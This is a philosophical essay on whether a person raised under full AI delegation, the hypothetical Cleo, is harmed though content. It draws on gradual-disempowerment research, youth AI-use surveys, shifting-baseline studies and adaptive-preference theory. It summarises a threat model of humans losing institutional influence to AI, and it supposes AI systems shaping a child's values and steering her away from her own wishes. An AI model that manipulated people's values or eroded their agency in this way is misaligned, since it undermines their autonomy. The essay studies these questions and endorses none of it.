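# Can people be harmed by lacking agency they never had and never miss?

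## People who would grow up letting AI decide for them

A person has agency when she forms her own aims, decides how to pursue them, and acts on the decision. People normally acquire it gradually in childhood, and most adults would be alarmed to lose it. Now that AI systems can advise, plan and act on a person's behalf, we can imagine a child growing up with software settling everything important from the start, and never taking over. No generation has yet grown up this way, so nobody can describe it from experience. Suppose someone who did were comfortable and happy and wanted nothing else. Would the upbringing have harmed her? The question belongs mostly to the philosophy of harm and of well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it.

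### Ann, Ben and Cleo

Three hypothetical people make the question easier to think about. Ann directs her own life. She trained as a nurse, left at thirty to open a bakery that failed, and now teaches. Ben also directed his own life until he was forty, when he got tired of it and handed his affairs to AI systems. They now choose his work, his budget, where he lives and whom he sees. AI systems have directed Cleo's life since she was born. They chose her school subjects and friends, and later her occupation and flat. They also chose what she would care about, by encouraging some interests and letting others drop.

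In *full delegation*, the arrangement that Ben entered and Cleo grew up in, AI systems choose a person's aims, plans and significant actions, and the person goes along with them. Cleo still makes small choices, such as between jam and marmalade, but nothing significant depends on them.

Several stipulations about Cleo rule out simpler explanations of any harm to her. She was born with ordinary native potential, meaning the abilities a person could develop given her inborn constitution. In Ann's family she would have turned out about as capable as Ann, so no disability explains what she lacks. She is healthy and safe, she has money and friends, and the systems look after her competently, so she is neither poor nor neglected. She also neither misses agency nor wants it. If someone offered her a month of running her own affairs, she would decline, preferring to leave them to the systems.

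Agency requires an ability, an opportunity to use it, and actually using it, so people can lack agency in different ways. A prisoner in solitary confinement can make plans but has no opportunity to carry them out. Ben, at least in his first years of delegation, could take back his affairs at any time but leaves the ability unused. Cleo never developed the ability, presumably because she had no opportunity as a child to decide anything that mattered (studies of animals and children bear on this). As an adult she formally has the opportunity, since nobody would stop her from overruling the systems, but she can make little use of it without the ability.

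Researchers who study AI users tend to mean something else by agency. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, define it as the ability to take meaningful action that shapes the world. They followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency. One business owner felt that AI had taken her from 60 percent of her potential to over 80. Some participants also worried. One man caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Beacock and colleagues warn that the felt boost may not bring any lasting capacity. Cleo could sincerely report the same boost, because her systems help her get a great deal done, even though she has had no part in deciding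 what any of it is for.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines disempowerment by outcomes instead of abilities. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions are out of line with her values. Someone who lets an AI draft a public comment that misstates her view is disempowered in this sense, even though she could have written the comment herself. Forgetting how to steer by the stars because she has GPS would not make her disempowered.

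Cleo is an awkward case for this definition. Her beliefs may be accurate, and her actions fit her values very well because the same systems supplied both. One sign of disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues looked for in conversations was regret, as when users said "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent, but Cleo would never say that. Sharma and colleagues also hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and Cleo fails that test. But the test rests on a premise about how people ought to come by their values, and anyone who thinks Cleo is fine will ask for an argument for it.

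### How such a generation could arise

Probably nobody would set out to raise a Cleo, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might drift into a similar condition. It argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. It also argues that these institutions have served people tolerably well in large part because firms needed workers and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. Votes and purchases influence institutions too, but much of people's influence comes from being needed, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen institutions that didn't need people. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions will no longer have that need.

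The first mechanism is competitive pressure. A firm that keeps humans checking every investment and supply decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI systems decide, and it may go under. Its managers can value human control and still give it up because their competitors have. States face the same pressure from rival states. Individuals face a milder version, since people who avoid AI miss out on more social life and culture as more of both happens through it.

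Kulveit and colleagues call another mechanism "anticipatory disinvestment". When firms and individuals expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train humans for it, so they cut back before the takeover happens. That leaves fewer capable humans, which makes the takeover more likely and more necessary. States could similarly invest less in schooling. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of public education to the state's need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would need both much less.

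All of this concerns humanity's control over large institutions, and the paper does not extend it to how children are raised. Deciding is a skill that children learn by making bad decisions while adults look on. If adults seldom make decisions of any consequence, parents and schools have less reason to tolerate those bad decisions. That seems plausible, but the pressure on a household is surely weaker than the pressure on a firm, since no competitor bankrupts a family for letting a twelve-year-old choose her own friends. Parents with time on their hands might even cultivate agency for its own sake, as people now learn the violin. To produce a whole generation of Cleos, the custom of letting AI decide would have to spread gradually, which is easier if each generation takes the conditions it grew up in as normal.

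Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. In *relative* disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth, through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income, while their share of economic influence shrinks. Cleo's disempowerment is relative. Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment would still be "an enormous loss of human potential", even if quality of life never fell below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing.

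This is very nearly the claim at issue, but they state it in one sentence, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and do not argue for it. That sentence also concerns a loss to humanity as a whole. Humanity might lose a great future even if every person alive enjoyed their life, so it remains open whether Cleo herself loses anything. They are more hesitant about culture. They picture AI companions as advisors, therapists and romantic partners, and call this kind of outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people could no longer steer where their culture goes. They also concede, in a footnote that a defender of Cleo's upbringing could cite, that many past cultures would have found the modern Western idea of freedom as a central source of human flourishing wrong or incomprehensible.

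### How far today's young people are from Cleo

Young people today are a long way from letting AI decide for them. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice, 33% had used it as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Narrower questions produce lower figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of American teenagers had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

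The statistic closest to Cleo's case comes from *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026), a survey of teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France who had all used a chatbot before. Among the Americans who used one daily, 49% agreed that they feel the need to consult a chatbot before making decisions, compared with 18% of those who used one less often. Daily use may cause this feeling, or teenagers who are unsure of themselves may become daily users. We can't tell which from a single survey. At least half of the teenagers in each country had also taken the same matters to a parent or a friend.

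People who ask for advice still exercise agency, because they choose the question and can ignore the answer. Wholesale delegation looks rare. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's assistant. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations fell into their most severe grade for delegated action, which covers users who outsource many decisions across different areas of life. This figure counts conversations rather than people and isn't limited to the young, and one transcript reveals little about how someone runs their life. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, so some people evidently like relying on an AI this heavily.

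But even they formed some aims of their own first. The youngest people in the Gallup survey were about eleven when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so all of them had already spent years making ordinary childhood decisions. Even the most dependent of them could therefore be like Ben, but none of them is like Cleo.

### Why Cleo is a puzzle

Whether Cleo's life goes badly depends partly on what makes any life go well, and philosophers' answers fall into three main families.

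Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of suffering. Cleo's days are pleasant, so by this standard she does well, quite possibly better than Ann, whose bakery failed.

According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Cleo wants the life she has.

Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. Their lists tend to include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and often autonomy, which is close to agency. If agency is on the list, Cleo lacks something that is good for her. The theorist then has to explain why agency belongs on the list, given that Cleo has no use for it.

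Even then the question of harm remains. Nearly everyone's life lacks some good thing or other, and nobody says that a person without perfect pitch has suffered a harm. So it is possible to grant that Cleo's life lacks a good and still deny that anything harmed her. The difficulty comes out when four claims stand side by side:

1. Cleo lost nothing.
2. Cleo minds nothing.
3. Something harms a person only if she loses something by it or minds something about it.
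4. Growing up under full delegation harmed Cleo.

Any three of these can be true together. All four cannot, and each has something going for it.

Ben's case shows why the first claim is attractive. He had agency at thirty-nine and had given it up by forty-one, so he has lost something, whether he cares or not. Cleo has never had more agency than she has now. The second claim is true by stipulation. The third fits ordinary cases well. A thief who empties an account that the owner never checks causes a loss that nobody minds. Someone born with a painful illness has lost nothing to it, but she minds the pain. A broken leg involves both a loss and a complaint. Without either, it is hard to see what the harm could be.

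The fourth claim rests on the feeling many people have, when they hear about Cleo, that something has gone wrong *for her* and not only for the society that produced her. If they are mistaken, parents who choose Cleo's upbringing over Ann's for their newborn do the child no harm, which is hard to accept.

The first claim depends on what counts as losing something. Cleo never had agency, but she did miss out on a life like Ann's, so someone who counts missing out as losing can reject the claim. Rejecting the second means finding some way in which Cleo does mind, which contradicts the terms of the example. Rejecting the third means holding that some conditions are bad to be in, whatever came before them and however they feel. Anyone who rejects the fourth has to explain why Cleo's story bothers people so much. One possible explanation is that when people try to imagine being Cleo, they imagine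 waking up tomorrow in her life with their own habits and ambitions intact, which is closer to being Ben.

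## How each generation takes its own starting point as normal

Ann's great-grandchildren could end up living like Cleo without anyone having chosen it. Ann's daughter might let software pick her school subjects, and the daughter's son might let it pick his friends as well. Each would see only a small difference from the arrangement they grew up with. Fisheries scientists and psychologists have studied this kind of drift, mostly in how people judge the natural world.

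The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this idea in a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. A baseline is the condition against which people compare the present one. Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the baseline and measured losses from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks and measured from those, so each generation could report a modest decline even as the total loss became severe. Pauly thought that scientists neglected older reports of abundance because they had no way of using anecdotes. For example, a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s, was annoyed that bluefin tuna kept getting into his nets.

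At least one official had noticed the pattern much earlier. In 1903 H. C. Dannevig, an Australian superintendent of fisheries investigations, reported how fishers answered when asked whether the supply of Murray cod was steady or falling. Their opinions changed remarkably evenly from the younger fishers to the older ones (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023, *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*).

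The psychologist Peter Kahn reached a similar idea through a 1995 study in which he and Batya Friedman interviewed 72 first, third and fifth graders from a poor Black neighbourhood in Houston. Two-thirds of the children knew about air and water pollution, and many could explain it well. Only a third thought that Houston had any, although Kahn (2015), in *Environmental Amnesia*, describes it as one of the most polluted cities in the United States, with a smell of oil on many days. Kahn thinks that recognising pollution requires comparing a place with somewhere cleaner, and these children had seldom been anywhere cleaner. He may be right, though the youngest children might also have thought of pollution as something that happens only in books.

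Kahn uses the term "environmental generational amnesia" for the way each generation builds its idea of a normal natural world from the environment of its childhood (*Environmental Generational Amnesia*, 2026). Pauly hoped that scientists could correct their baselines by consulting old records. Kahn is less hopeful, because a baseline absorbed in early childhood goes deeper than anything a person reads later (*Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature*, 2026). If so, reading biographies of self-directed people would do little to change what Cleo finds normal. Kahn also describes the body of research as "still modest".

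### Generational and personal amnesia

Researchers distinguish two kinds of amnesia about the past. In *generational amnesia*, younger people never knew the earlier state. In *personal amnesia*, people lived through the change but remember the past as more like the present than it was.

Generational amnesia fits Cleo, although the name is odd because she has nothing to forget. She may know that people used to choose their own work, just as people today know that their ancestors ploughed with oxen. But she doesn't see choosing her work as the normal way to live.

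Ben is susceptible to personal amnesia, meaning he could forget how much he once decided for himself. At forty-one, he clearly remembers choosing a job and regretting it. By seventy, he may believe that he never decided much and that his parents and employers had always settled things for him. He would then wrongly see the handover as a minor change.

### What the field studies measured

The best-known test of Pauly's idea comes from Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005), in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*. They surveyed 108 fishers from three generations on a coast of Mexico where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the young ones did. On their best day ever, they had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a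 large reef fish. A difference that large is hard to explain just by the old fishers having had more years in which to have an exceptional day. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, even though people who remembered them were still alive.

A weakness of interviews like these is that old people may remember the past as better than it was. Sarah Papworth and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, therefore set two conditions for showing that a baseline has shifted. The environment must have changed, according to biological data, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with those data. If both conditions are met, a difference between old and young people's perceptions suggests generational amnesia. People show personal amnesia when they lived through the change but describe the past as if it had been like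 the present. Papworth and colleagues asked residents of a Yorkshire village which birds were common now and twenty years earlier, and compared the answers with bird survey data. They found signs of both kinds of amnesia. Older residents had a more accurate picture of the earlier bird life, while some people who had lived there throughout thought it had been the same as today's.

Many places lack the data to meet these conditions. Mongabay's *Shifting baselines in Cabo Verde after 50 years of declining fish stocks* (2024), a report by an environmental news outlet, describes interviews with more than 150 fishers and fishmongers in that West African island country. The interviewers brought a tape measure and an identification guide to make people's memories more exact. Fishers aged 50 and over recalled a median catch of 200 kilograms on their best day, and younger fishers' answers differed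 markedly. But officials had collected catch data at only one beach, so the researchers relied on memories and lacked the records needed to check them.

The most thorough review, Soga and Gaston's *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024), covers 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages perceived environmental change. Thirteen measures gave mixed results. In 55 of the other 64, older people held the higher baseline, meaning they remembered a better environment or saw more decline. The pattern was strongest for depleted natural resources such as fish (22 of 23) and weaker for climate change (24 of 31).

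These figures record only the direction of each result, so a tiny difference counts as much as a huge one. In one Italian study the youngest fishers listed over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest, while in other studies the age groups hardly differed. The studies averaged 2 out of 5 on a quality scale, and few had the historical data to rule out rosy memories. Soga and Gaston think such memories are unlikely to explain much, since almost all of the places really were deteriorating. More seriously, every study compared age groups at a single moment instead of following the same population over the years to see whether its baseline fell. It seems safe to conclude that the young usually perceive less of a decline than the old do, but nobody can yet say how much less, or how quickly the gap grows.

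### Noticing less, accepting more, and being worse off

People who write about shifting baselines often run together three claims:

1. People stop noticing that something has declined.
2. The standard of what they find acceptable falls.
3. They are worse off.

The interviews are direct evidence of what people notice, but there is less evidence about what they find acceptable. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* (2025) describes how a British conservation body set restoration goals in 2012 for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. The body relied on data from the previous ten years, which left out two centuries of losses, so its goals were lower than they would have been with data from a longer period. McClenachan and Neal (2023), in *Forgotten whales, fading codfish*, found that fishers' past experience limits what they think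 an ecosystem could become. However, Alleway and colleagues cite research in which shifting baselines had little or no influence on how people perceived environmental change.

We can't learn from interviews about grouper whether young fishers in the Gulf of California are worse off than their grandfathers were. They have far fewer grouper, but they may also have better engines and better doctors. To find out whether the emptier sea makes their lives worse, someone would have to look at the rest of their lives and decide what counts as a good life.

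Kahn goes on to claim harm, and recognizes that this claim needs a further argument. Kahn (2011) points out in *Adaptation and the Future of Human Life* that people can adapt to almost anything and still not do well. Someone who moves next to a freeway soon stops hearing the traffic, but the noise can keep stressing the body. A doctor could in principle measure that stress even if the resident doesn't notice it.

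It is less clear what anyone could measure in Kahn's next example. A child grows up without ever hearing music and as an adult says sincerely that he doesn't care for it. Kahn thinks he has suffered a "harm of unfulfilled flourishing", which means missing a benefit he could have had, and perhaps should have had. He can suffer this harm without knowing about it. Cleo's situation seems very similar to his.

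Kahn judges harm by what a creature has the capacity for, whatever it believes about itself. A wolf that paces its cage at a zoo lives an impoverished life. A dog descends from wolves but isn't harmed by not being one, because its capacities have changed. Kahn even says that the harm of slavery would disappear if a people remained enslaved for so many hundreds of generations that they became another species, with no more wish for freedom than a dog has to be a wolf. Cleo was born with the same native potential as Ann, so on this view her life is impoverished like the caged wolf's. That conclusion depends entirely on the premise that capacities set the standard, which no fishing survey supports or undermines.

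Kahn also gives a case in which the harm goes away as the baseline shifts. Adults who move from the countryside to a crowded city may struggle there for the rest of their lives, while their children, who know nothing else, have few of the same difficulties. If those difficulties are the only harm, the city harms the parents but not the children. Someone who thinks Cleo is fine would say she is like these children, and that only people like Ann would find her life hard to bear.

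### Where agency differs from fish

Nearly everyone agrees that a fishing village would rather have more fish, so a record of declining fish stocks is close to a record of loss. Researchers could also count how many significant choices the average person makes in a year, and plot the fall from Ann's generation to Cleo's. The graph would show that agency had declined, but whether the decline was bad would remain as disputed as before, because people are often glad to decide less, as most airline passengers are glad to leave the flying to the pilots.

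Baselines can also rise. Soga and Gaston found few cases of younger people having a higher baseline than older people, but they note that researchers may not have looked for them. Agency is an obvious candidate, since parents in many past societies chose a child's occupation and spouse, which plenty of people today would find intolerable. Ann's idea of a normal amount of agency may be recent and unusually high. Whether such standards hold only relative to a society is a separate question.

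The drift is also more worrying for agency, because full delegation affects the abilities people would use to reconsider their standards. A young fisher facing an empty sea can look at a photograph of his grandfather's catch and see at once what has gone, because he knows what a fish is and what it is worth. Cleo can read about people who ran their own lives, but she has almost no experience of making a serious decision to compare with theirs. A falling baseline for agency is therefore probably harder to correct than one for fish. Nobody has tested this, and even if it is true, it means only that Cleo's generation would be poor at noticing a harm, not that there is one.

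### Whether Ann's starting point is any better

If Cleo finds full delegation normal only because she grew up with it, then perhaps Ann finds self-direction normal for the same reason, and has no better claim to be right.

Conservationists have faced this objection too. Alleway and colleagues warn about "nostalgic pasts", in which people imagine a landscape that humans had never touched. Such pictures leave out the Indigenous people who had looked after the land for thousands of years, and colonisers used them to justify taking it. A picture of the early twenty-first century as a time when people directed their own lives would also leave out a lot, including the people who took the only job available in their town.

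Older people have also long predicted the ruin of the young. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a god, Theuth, who offers the art of writing to an Egyptian king as an aid to memory and wisdom. The king replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on written marks instead of their own memory, and that they will seem wise without being so. He had a point about memory, since few people learn thousands of lines of a poem by heart when they can look them up. Yet hardly anyone thinks literacy made people worse off overall, so the king could be right that an ability would decline but still misjudge how much that mattered.

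In *Kids these days* (2019), John Protzko and Jonathan Schooler investigated why such complaints keep coming back. In five studies with 3,458 American adults, they asked how today's children compare with those of earlier generations. People tended to see a decline in respect for elders, intelligence and enjoyment of reading, especially in whichever of these they were strong in themselves. Well-read adults were especially likely to think that children no longer enjoy reading, and more intelligent adults that children were getting less intelligent. Protzko and Schooler suggest that people notice others' shortcomings most where they themselves excel, and that they project their present qualities back onto the children they grew up with. An adult who reads a lot would thus remember their childhood peers as keen readers and think less of today's children by comparison.

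This gives some reason to distrust Ann. Because she is self-directed, she is especially likely to overestimate how self-directed everyone used to be and to judge Cleo harshly for falling short. The same presumably goes for philosophers who write in praise of autonomy. Still, the memory bias can't explain away the decline in Cleo's case, because the example stipulates that she has much less agency than Ann. A biased person's judgement can also be correct. The old fishers in the Gulf of California judged from their own starting point too, and fish populations there really had collapsed. But we have no comparable data on agency, so we need another way to check whether Ann's judgement is more than attachment to what she knows.

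### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for status quo bias, which is a preference for the existing state of things merely because it exists. If someone thinks a change in one direction would be bad, and a change in the opposite direction would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is about the best possible. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation for their view. Bostrom and Ord were writing about human enhancement. Many people oppose raising human intelligence by technical means but don't want to lower it either, and it would be quite a coincidence if it were already at the best level.

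Ann thinks it would be bad for people to have much less agency than she has. To apply the test, we ask her whether it would also be bad for them to have more, such as a greater say over their working hours or medical treatment. If she would welcome that, she isn't defending the present level, and she passes. If she wouldn't, she can reasonably answer that decisions take time and effort, and that too many of them leave too little of either for the rest of life. She could even let an AI do her taxes and agree that people today decide too much, while still thinking that much less agency would be bad.

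Bostrom and Ord accept that the burdens of a transition can be a good reason to leave things alone. Those burdens help explain what is bad about Ben's handover, since he had forty years of habits and projects that depended on running his own life. But Cleo never went through a transition, so they can't explain what is bad about her upbringing.

The test also applies to Cleo's contemporaries, who think that more agency would be bad for them. If they would also object to having less, with the systems choosing between jam and marmalade for them too, they have to explain why the amount they have now is exactly right.

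Bostrom and Ord add a "double reversal test", which can be adapted to agency. Suppose an illness is about to weaken people's ability to run their lives, and a training programme would exactly offset it. Most people in Ann's world would want the programme. Years later, the illness is about to die out but the effects of the training will remain, so people will become more self-directed than they were originally. If they should not undo the training, that is some reason to think more agency would have been good from the start, since the wish to keep things as they are can't explain why people would accept the increase. However, Cleo's contemporaries might never want the programme at all, because the systems would look after everyone regardless. The test can show that a person's judgements are inconsistent with each other, but it can't show which of two people is right if each has consistent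 judgements.

### De Brigard's experiment

Ann can pass the reversal test, but her horror at Cleo's life might still owe a lot to its unfamiliarity. An experiment by the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suggests how strong that influence can be. It reworks Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give people whatever experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, and many philosophers have concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

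De Brigard reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine a stranger at the door who tells them that they have been living in such a machine all along, by mistake. They can stay, with no memory of the conversation, or return to their real lives. 46% chose to stay when the stranger gave no details about their real lives, 87% when he said they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

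If people refuse to enter Nozick's machine because they care so much about reality, most of them should want to leave once they learn that they are already in it. Only about half did, even when they would be rich outside it. De Brigard attributes both the refusal to enter and the choice to stay to a reluctance to give up the life one knows, whether or not it is real.

These were small groups of students answering a question about a very strange situation. Wanting to keep one's own friends and memories also isn't obviously a bias, even after learning that a computer produced them. And about half of the students said they would leave a familiar life for a real one they knew nothing about, so familiarity can't have been all that mattered to them. The experiment also concerned reality rather than agency. A closer test would tell people that software had secretly steered every important choice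 they had made, and ask whether they wanted it to stop.

If attachment to the familiar has a similar influence on preferences about agency, it affects both women. Ann would be horrified to swap lives with Cleo, and some of that horror probably comes from having to leave her own. Cleo turned down a month of running her own affairs, but she has never known any life except her current one. Her refusal may be what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one formed in response to restricted options, or it may be the ordinary reluctance that De Brigard's students showed. Either way, it is weak evidence that full delegation suits her better.

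## Whether being content shows that nothing is missing

Cleo's refusal of a month in charge of her own affairs is weak evidence that she is fine, but her lifelong contentment is better evidence. Contentment must have some bearing on how well a life goes, and the dispute is over what that bearing is.

Almost everyone agrees that Cleo's contentment is good for her in itself. It can also be evidence that nothing is missing from her life, but only if she would be less content if something were. People usually notice when they are short of food, sleep or company, so if they are content they probably have enough of these. It is much less obvious that someone raised under full delegation would notice a lack of agency, even if it were bad for her.

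People can fail to register a serious lack even when it affects their bodies. In India in 1944, after the Bengal famine, widows suffered more malnutrition and related illness than widowers. Yet only 2.5% of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers. The economist Amartya Sen used these figures to argue against judging how people are doing by how satisfied they are. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, explains that the women were used to getting less food and care than men. We know their contentment was poor evidence about their health because their health could be checked separately. There is no such check for Cleo, because everyone agrees that she lacks agency and the dispute is about whether that is bad for her.

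### The case for "no harm", and undiscovered betrayal

Hedonists have a stronger case than people tend to think for saying that nothing harmed Cleo. They can say that agency is valuable for what it does for people. It helps them get what they enjoy, it protects them from others who would run their lives badly, and many people like making decisions. Cleo's systems provide the enjoyment and the protection, and she never acquired a taste for deciding. It is hard to name anything else agency would do for her.

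Hedonists can also explain why Cleo's story is disturbing. Nearly everyone in history who had no say over their own life suffered for it, so people have learned to recoil from such lives. They may still recoil when a thought experiment removes the suffering, much as someone on a glass floor feels afraid despite knowing it will hold. If so, people would feel that something had gone wrong for Cleo whether or not anything had.

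But even a hedonist shouldn't conclude from Cleo's contentment that she is missing no pleasure, since people don't long for pleasures they have never had. John Stuart Mill, himself an unusual hedonist, warned in *Utilitarianism* (1861) against confusing happiness with contentment, because a creature that can enjoy very little is the easiest to satisfy completely. Ann may have enjoyed her bakery's good months more than Cleo has ever enjoyed anything. The hedonist therefore has to compare the pleasure in Cleo's life with the pleasure in the life she would otherwise have led.

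In *Death* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel objects to hedonism itself. If what you don't know can't hurt you, he argues, then a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back suffers no misfortune, provided he never finds out and nothing unpleasant comes of it. Nagel finds this hard to accept, and supports his view by asking why finding out would upset the man. The natural answer is that betrayal is bad, and he has just learned that it happened to him. A hedonist has to say instead that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they discover it. That makes the suffering hard to understand, since until the discovery there was apparently nothing for him to be upset about.

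A hedonist might reply that false friends usually do damage in the end, so it is useful for people to hate betrayal even in the rare cases where it does none. This explains why people get upset, but not why their distress seems justified. Nagel has the stronger argument here, and if he is right, a person can be badly off without feeling it.

The betrayed man, though, cares about loyalty and falsely believes that he has it, while Cleo has no such false belief. If someone told her exactly how the systems shaped her interests, she wouldn't mind, so there would be no justified distress for Nagel's argument to explain. The betrayal example therefore shows that people can suffer a misfortune without knowing about it, but it doesn't show that they can suffer one that they wouldn't mind if they knew.

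Nagel has other examples in which the person wouldn't care. One is an adult whom a brain injury reduces to the state of a contented infant, but unlike Cleo, he has lost something. Another is a man who cheerfully wastes his life looking for a way to communicate with asparagus plants. He is closer to Cleo, because he might carry on just as cheerfully if someone explained the problem to him. Anyone who pities him must believe that some ways of spending a life are better than others, however much a person enjoys them. Many people believe this, but a hedonist doesn't, and Nagel mentions the man only in passing.

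### What desire theorists and objective-list theorists can say

Desire theorists can easily explain why secret betrayal is bad for the man, since he wanted loyal friends and didn't have them. They have more trouble finding anything wrong with Cleo's life, because she has what she wants.

Few of them hold the view in that simple form, because people often want things out of ignorance, such as a glass of water they don't know is poisoned. The usual fix is to count only what a person would want for herself if she were rational and fully informed. But it is hard to say what a fully informed Cleo would want.

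The repair may also be unnecessary. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that a theory based on people's attitudes can do without such corrections and still explain why the well-being of people who have adapted to oppression should not be limited to getting what they now favour. One way to develop this idea is to compare whole lives. In Ann's family, Cleo would have come to want things she doesn't want now, and she might have got many of them. Perhaps that life would have contained more satisfied desires than her present one, even though she has no unsatisfied desires now.

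However, adding desires and then satisfying them doesn't always make a life better. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined someone who offers to get you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure. You would wake every morning with a very strong desire for it, and he would always supply it at once. This would add thousands of strong, satisfied desires to your life, but hardly anyone would think it an improvement. To say that Ann's desires are worth having and the addict's are not, a desire theorist needs a way to rank desires, and it is unclear what could provide the ranking if Cleo's own attitudes don't.

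Objective-list theorists give contentment a smaller role. Most put happiness or pleasure on the list, so they agree that Cleo's life has much that is good for her. Her life could even be better than that of a miserable person who is self-directed. But they have no reason to treat her happiness as evidence that she has the other items on the list, just as a man's happiness isn't evidence that he knows any chemistry.

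### Sour grapes

One way to challenge the evidence from Cleo's contentment is to ask where that contentment came from. In a fable by Aesop, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster built a theory on this story in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He argues that the fox's preference can't justify keeping the grapes from him, because he stopped wanting them only once he was convinced that he couldn't have them. Utilitarians who want to satisfy people's wants, by contrast, would see no loss in denying the fox grapes he doesn't want. Elster called preferences that people form as the fox did *adaptive preferences*.

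In Elster's account, the fox first wants the grapes and then finds that they are out of reach. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that wanting something unattainable is painful, and that the mind relieves the pain by dropping the desire without the person noticing. A fox who deliberately cultivated a taste for lower-hanging fruit would not have an adaptive preference in this sense.

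Ben could be like the fox if he had wanted to keep running his life, found it too much for him, and then persuaded himself that he had never cared for it. Cleo is less like the fox because she had no earlier desire to direct her life that circumstances forced her to give up, unless we count a toddler's desire to do up her own buttons. Perhaps she insisted on this at two, and the systems patiently distracted her until she stopped. If so, she once had a small desire for agency and adapted to its frustration, although wanting to do up buttons is very different from wanting to choose one's occupation.

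Elster also thought that adaptation tends to reverse when the options come back. If the fox wants grapes again once someone lowers the vine, his earlier contempt for them was adaptive, but if he tries one and still dislikes it, his dislike comes from learning what grapes are like. When someone offered Cleo a month of running her own affairs, she felt no desire for it. On Elster's account this suggests that her preference isn't adaptive, but it may only mean that she had no earlier desire to return to.

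Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, likewise defines adaptive preference formation as the unconscious altering of preferences in light of the available options. Colburn objects that a hidden influence has shaped the preference, so the person hasn't decided on it for herself. This objection applies to Cleo as long as she doesn't know how the systems shaped her tastes. It weakens once someone tells her and her tastes stay the same, although she still didn't decide on them.

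### Defining adaptive preferences by what people prefer

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks that whether a preference is a problem depends on its object, not only on how it arose. A child who longs to fly like a bird is better off when he gives up the idea. Adults who once dreamed of being the world's greatest opera singer have usually adapted without noticing, and nobody worries about them. In *Women and Human Development* (2001), Nussbaum contrasts such people with women she met in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, who had no electricity, teachers or bus service and didn't think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. Like Cleo, these women hadn't given up an earlier desire. Nussbaum thinks their preference is wrong because they are content without things that everyone ought to have.

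*The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo 2014) points out that Nussbaum never defines "adaptive preference" and reconstructs a definition from her examples. Nussbaum has a list of central *capabilities*, which are real opportunities to do and be what a human life requires, such as having good health and planning one's own life. On the broadest version of the reconstructed definition, a preference is adaptive if it fails to reflect the value of something on the list. A narrower version also requires that unjust deprivation caused the failure.

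Cleo fits the broad definition because she sees no value in planning her own life. She needn't have wanted anything else before. Whether she fits the narrow definition depends on whether her upbringing was unjust, which is disputed. But she fits the broad definition so easily only because it already counts planning one's life as valuable. Her contentment is dismissed because her preference is adaptive, and her preference is considered adaptive because she fails to value something valuable. Someone who thinks Cleo is fine would deny that she fails to value anything valuable.

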